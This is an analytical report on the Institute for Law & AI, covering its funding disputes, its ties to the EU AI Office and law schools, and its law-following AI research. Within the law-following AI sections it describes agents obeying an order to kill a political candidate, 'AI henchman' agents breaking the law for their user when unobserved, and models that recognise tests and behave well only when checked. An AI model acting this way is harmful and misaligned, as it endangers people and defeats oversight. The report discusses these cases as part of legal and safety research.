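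The strongest link of this kind is with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. Two former LawAI research scholars started there in 2025. By the time LawAI published its annual report, two more had accepted jobs there for 2026, and a former summer fellow was also due to join. Winter advised the Office through his work on the code of practice, and in July 2025 he urged the European Parliament to strengthen it with more resources.

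Having former fellows at the Office gives LawAI useful contacts and probably some influence over how the Office thinks about the law. But they now answer to the Office, and LawAI doesn't claim to direct them. The shortage of people who understand both AI and regulation may also explain much of the hiring.

Other fellows have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. Some alumni have joined AI companies. LawAI received 6,089 fellowship applications in 2025, up from 638 the year before, so it can be selective about whom it trains.

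### The dispute over concentrated funding

Critics have objected to this combination of money and careers since at least October 2023, though mostly at larger organisations. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created. Fellows worked for senators who were drafting AI laws. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND, a large research organisation, more than $15 million that year, and supplied nearly all the funding of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Lazzaro (2023) covered the story in *Fortune* and called the influence covert.

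Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that attention to existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Raji also feared that licensing advanced AI would protect the companies already in the lead, because few others could meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy had links to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

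Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the organization also funded people who didn't share its worries about catastrophe. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies, not small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND and CSET both said funders didn't control their conclusions.

Levine's point about small companies is reasonable, and the article on compute thresholds that Winter co-wrote relies on the same idea. But a start-up that grows large enough to compete with OpenAI will cross the threshold and face costs that OpenAI can more easily afford, so Raji could also be right about serious competitors.

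The replies on hiring were less convincing. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed people with other views. Even without screening, a programme like this will tend to attract people who already share its funder's concerns.

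David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, mainly wanted the public to know who was really paying for the fellows. Supporters answered that Congress needed outside help because it had so few technical experts of its own. That is a good reason to have fellowships, but Congress could accept the help and still disclose who pays for it.

The surge capacity report recommends reforming the Intergovernmental Personnel Act or creating a new hiring power. Politico identified the Act as the law that lets groups like Horizon pay people working in government. A reserve of outside experts could raise the same questions about who pays them and what they believe.

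Criticism has continued since 2023, some of it now from the right. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* returned to Horizon and its $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy. The links between AI companies and safety funding may also grow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of money, $40 billion a year, depends on two stock market listings. Groups that want to restrain AI companies would then rely on donors whose wealth rises with AI share prices.

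The AI industry also spends heavily to influence policy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put donations from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political groups at over $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections, about 35 times LawAI's spending in 2025. Political donations and research funding serve different purposes, and the donors don't all want the same laws, but a complaint about concentrated influence over AI policy should cover both kinds of spending.

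No prominent critic of Open Philanthropy's influence appears to have named LawAI. In 2023 it was a small charity still called the Legal Priorities Project, and Horizon and RAND were much easier targets. Bliss (2024) did study the organisation by name in *Existential Advocacy*, drawing on 53 interviews with people in and around the field. He reported the complaint that the wider movement neglects present injustice, but he had spent a year in residence at the organisation, so he was hardly a hostile outsider.

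Bliss also asked how lawyers can be accountable to future generations, who have no way to object. Unlike ordinary clients, people who don't exist yet can't dismiss their lawyers. Funders are among the few outsiders with much power over a group that has such clients, so who they are matters more than it would for a law firm.

LawAI says that donations help it remain "independent of commercial or political influences". Its finances broadly support its claim of commercial independence, as services brought in only 1.9% of its income in 2024. In 2022, however, two of its five directors, O'Keefe and Leung, worked at OpenAI. Both have since left the board.

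But LawAI could be independent of companies and parties and still depend on a large donor. It also describes its donors as a "diverse group", which is hard to check because it doesn't name them and most of one year's donations came through a single sponsor. There is no evidence that a donor has changed LawAI's legal conclusions. LawAI could address much of the doubt by publishing the names of its largest donors and the share each one gives.

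## How does LawAI work with law schools?

LawAI works with law schools mostly through individual professors, who hold LawAI titles, write papers with its staff and come to its events. There is no sign that their universities direct any of this. The main exception is Cambridge, where LawAI has a partnership with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre rather than a law faculty.

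### Professors with LawAI titles

LawAI's closest tie to a law school is Winter's joint post at Cambridge, so much of its work there depends on one person. Martínez, a LawAI board member, is a fellow and instructor at the University of Chicago Law School.

Other professors have their main job elsewhere. In its 2025 report, LawAI lists Peter Salib and Alan Rozenshtein as visiting senior fellows, without naming their universities, and Weil, of Touro University, as a non-resident senior fellow. All three appear among the research staff. Research affiliates have a separate list, and eight of the twelve work in law schools or law faculties:

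| Research affiliate | University |
|---|---|
| Yonathan Arbel | Alabama |
| John Bliss | Denver |
| Jack Boeglin | Pennsylvania |
| Kevin Frazier | Texas |
| Noam Kolt | Hebrew University of Jerusalem |
| Anat Lior | Drexel |
| Chinmayi Sharma | Fordham |
| Jack Thorlin | Arkansas |

LawAI doesn't explain in its report what these titles require or whether they are paid, but its publications give some idea of the work involved. Professors with such titles wrote three of the eight works that the Legal Frontiers team featured for 2025. In one, Rozenshtein warned that AI could remove the human officials who now restrain a president. Rozenshtein and Sharma wrote another with Parth Nobel, about which parts of an AI system developers should make public. Weil wrote the third, about liability.

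A professor can also work closely with LawAI without holding a title there. Ramakrishnan, the Yale co-author of the article on law-following AI, isn't on LawAI's list of staff and affiliates.

### The argument for law-following AI

O'Keefe, who is also a research affiliate at GovAI, first proposed law-following AI in 2022, in a series of posts on forums for AI safety researchers. A commenter on the first post, *Law-Following AI 1*, thought a law-following AI would be strictly harder to build than an AI that lets people switch it off.

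The full version appeared in the *Fordham Law Review* three years later. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued roughly as follows:

1. AI companies are trying to build agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as well as an expert would.
2. People commit many crimes and other legal wrongs with computers, so these agents will be able to commit them too.
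3. An agent that is only loyal to its user will break the law when that helps the user and detection is unlikely. The article calls such an agent an "AI henchman".
4. Punishing the user afterwards often isn't enough, especially when the user is a government official with legal immunity.
5. AI models can already read and apply laws written in ordinary language, so developers don't have to translate each statute into code.
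6. The law should therefore impose duties on the agents themselves. It should also require people to design them to refuse illegal actions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government.

In one of the article's two fictional examples, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents look up the candidate's travel plans, hack the self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a legal duty to disobey and might also fear prison, but the agents have no such fear, and the president may expect immunity from prosecution. Law-following agents would refuse the order, so the candidate's safety wouldn't depend on the threat of a later trial.

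O'Keefe and his co-authors compared this with how the law treats companies. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and a director who deliberately makes a company break the law breaches a duty to the company. The law therefore already builds some obedience into one kind of artificial actor. They cared most that AI agents obey the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. They didn't demand perfect obedience to every law, and they thought an agent might sometimes be allowed to take a legal risk.

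### Objections and replies

*The Law-Following AI Framework*, by the independent researcher Hernandez Delgado (2025), is the most substantial outside criticism, but it accepts the legal half of the proposal. Spain, for example, already lets authorities fine investment funds and other entities that are not legal persons, and could treat AI agents similarly.

Hernandez Delgado objected to the technical half, saying the article gave no technical reason to think that making an AI follow the law is easier than making it follow human values. Some models have recognised tests and adjusted their behaviour to pass them, and an agent could learn to look law-abiding in the same way. Moving from values to law may not avoid moral disputes either, because an agent that follows only the letter of the law will exploit loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to judge what each law is for.

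LawAI doesn't appear to have answered this criticism directly, but *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, contains part of an answer. It argues that law has recognised sources, such as constitutions and statutes, and courts that settle disagreements, while morality has neither. It also discusses agents that predict how a court would rule. Such an agent would need to understand the moral reasoning judges use, but its developer wouldn't have to choose a morality for it.

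This is a reasonable reply to the point about the spirit of the law. It doesn't address agents that behave well only when tested, because an agent can still break a clearer rule when nobody is checking. The original article also accepted that agents would not follow the law by default.

In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) argued that the new legal duties are better in some cases than the alternative of having a court ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe expected agents to increasingly do things no human can do, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, which would make the human comparison very strained. The comparison would also be useless for new laws that apply only to AI, since no human could break them. It could still work for many ordinary cases, like fraud.

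### From one article to a research community

From the start, LawAI planned to build a research community around law-following AI. On 13 May 2025, O'Keefe announced the working paper and a workshop together in the newsletter *Jural Networks*. The next day, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) published a short version, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, in *Lawfare*. In July, Winter recommended the proposal to a committee of the European Parliament, before workshop participants had tested it and before the law review had published it.

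The workshop took place at Christ's College, Cambridge, from 6 to 8 August, with support from the Leverhulme Centre and ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. More than forty scholars came, mostly from law and computer science. The proceedings, published in May 2026, have 32 authors, 20 of whom had no LawAI post, fellowship or affiliation listed in its 2025 report. The workshop reached people outside LawAI's circle, including Mihailis Diamantis of the University of Iowa. The original article had borrowed his method for inferring a company's state of mind. He told LawAI that the workshop had produced ideas for papers and new collaborations.

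Much of the discussion was critical. Some participants worried about agents that follow the law too rigidly. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and software that never makes exceptions could apply a law far more strictly than legislators intended.

Others doubted that an agent could have duties without rights, because a court might need to give it a lawyer, an appeal and some legal defences to decide fairly whether it had broken the law. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that this "seems correct", though they still thought agents would need far fewer rights than people. This is a change from the article, which had presented duties without any rights as a workable legal category.

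Participants disagreed less about government. Few disputed that the threat of lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials. The case for law-following AI is therefore stronger in government than in private business, where several participants thought ordinary liability could be enough.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by a broader group including Kolt and Caputo, divides a larger field called legal alignment into three kinds of research. The first, which includes law-following AI, uses the content of laws to decide how AI should behave. The second adapts the methods judges use to interpret unclear rules, so that an AI can apply its own instructions in situations their writers didn't foresee. The third uses legal concepts to address problems of trust and cooperation.

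The paper's 17 authors include scholars at Harvard, Stanford and Princeton, so research on the subject is no longer confined to LawAI. But people close to LawAI still did much of the work, since three of the paper's four lead authors and core contributors are O'Keefe and the LawAI affiliates Kolt and Boeglin.

LawAI scheduled a second workshop for June 2026. It also planned its first summer school on law-following AI for that year, to introduce early-career academics to the subject.

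### The Cambridge Commentary

The EU's AI Act has 113 articles, 13 annexes and 180 recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain the law's aims). Courts have had little time to interpret it, so a company's lawyer or a regulator with a question about an article may turn to a commentary. Finck's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* covers the whole Act, while the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* covers only the rules for general-purpose models.

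Winter is the general editor, and LawAI produces the work with the Leverhulme Centre. About a dozen outside contributors and a team of LawAI editors work on it, and at least one LawAI summer fellow took part. It launched in April 2026 with Chapter V of the Act, which contains the central rules for these models, and the editors planned to add more parts as they finished them.

According to LawAI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), contributors identify where the Act is ambiguous, give the strongest arguments for each reading, and say which reading they favour, if any.

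This approach is particularly useful because Winter also advised the European AI Office on its code of practice, which covers some of the same rules. That experience makes Winter well qualified to edit the commentary, but it could also make the interpretations behind the code seem more natural than they are. Readers can judge those interpretations better if the commentary includes the opposing arguments.

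### Fellowships and events

LawAI reported that fellowship applications rose about nine and a half times, from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025. Part of that increase probably came from adding a winter fellowship. Applications to the summer fellowship alone rose almost eightfold, to 4,971.

LawAI's fellowships are open to law students, professionals and academics. Fellows choose US law, EU law or Legal Frontiers, and each gets a research mentor. They can also spend a week in Washington or Cambridge, where they meet people who work in policy.

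LawAI held three main events in 2025, with more than 200 participants and more than 50 experts and moderators. Besides the workshop, it ran a five-day Summer Institute on Law and AI in Virginia, with talks on topics like liability and export controls, and a four-day Cambridge Forum on EU law. These two were open to students and working lawyers as well as academics, and they must have accounted for most of the participants.

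All these figures come from LawAI, and they measure interest rather than influence. A paid fellowship in a fashionable subject will attract many people who know little about the organisation offering it. LawAI's report omits the number of fellows it accepted, so the figures don't show how selective it was. The number of participants who went on to publish in the field or teach it would be a better measure, but LawAI gives only examples, such as Henry Thompson, a former summer fellow who is now an assistant professor of economics at the University of Mississippi and co-wrote the workshop proceedings.

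### What each side gains, and who checks the work

LawAI gets expertise that it would struggle to hire full time, and its ideas reach people who teach future lawyers. Professors get new research topics, collaborators, an audience among policymakers, and publications that count at their own universities. The University of Alabama's law school, for example, lists the workshop proceedings among its faculty's articles, crediting only Arbel and O'Keefe (2026). Open Philanthropy, which funds LawAI, has also funded some professors' research through their universities.

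Publishing in a law review gives LawAI's work academic standing, but law reviews vet articles differently from peer-reviewed journals. Students edit most American law reviews, including Fordham's. They choose the articles and closely check the footnotes. *Law-Following AI* has more than 250. Peer-reviewed journals ask independent specialists to judge whether the argument is sound, and an editor can reject the paper on their advice. Student editors may be very good at catching a misquoted case, but they are less likely to know whether a method of training AI works. A computer scientist reviewing the article might well have made Hernandez Delgado's complaint about the missing technical argument.

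O'Keefe and colleagues got expert comments before publication. They thanked 19 people by name, including several AI researchers, but eight of the 19 were LawAI staff, fellows or affiliates. People who comment on a draft as a favour also can't stop its publication.

The legal alignment paper went through OpenReview, a website that computer science journals and conferences use for peer review. Kolt and colleagues made more modest claims in it, describing obedience to law as a "lower bound" for safe AI, to be combined with other methods. The reviewers may have influenced this, and so may the wider range of people who wrote the paper.
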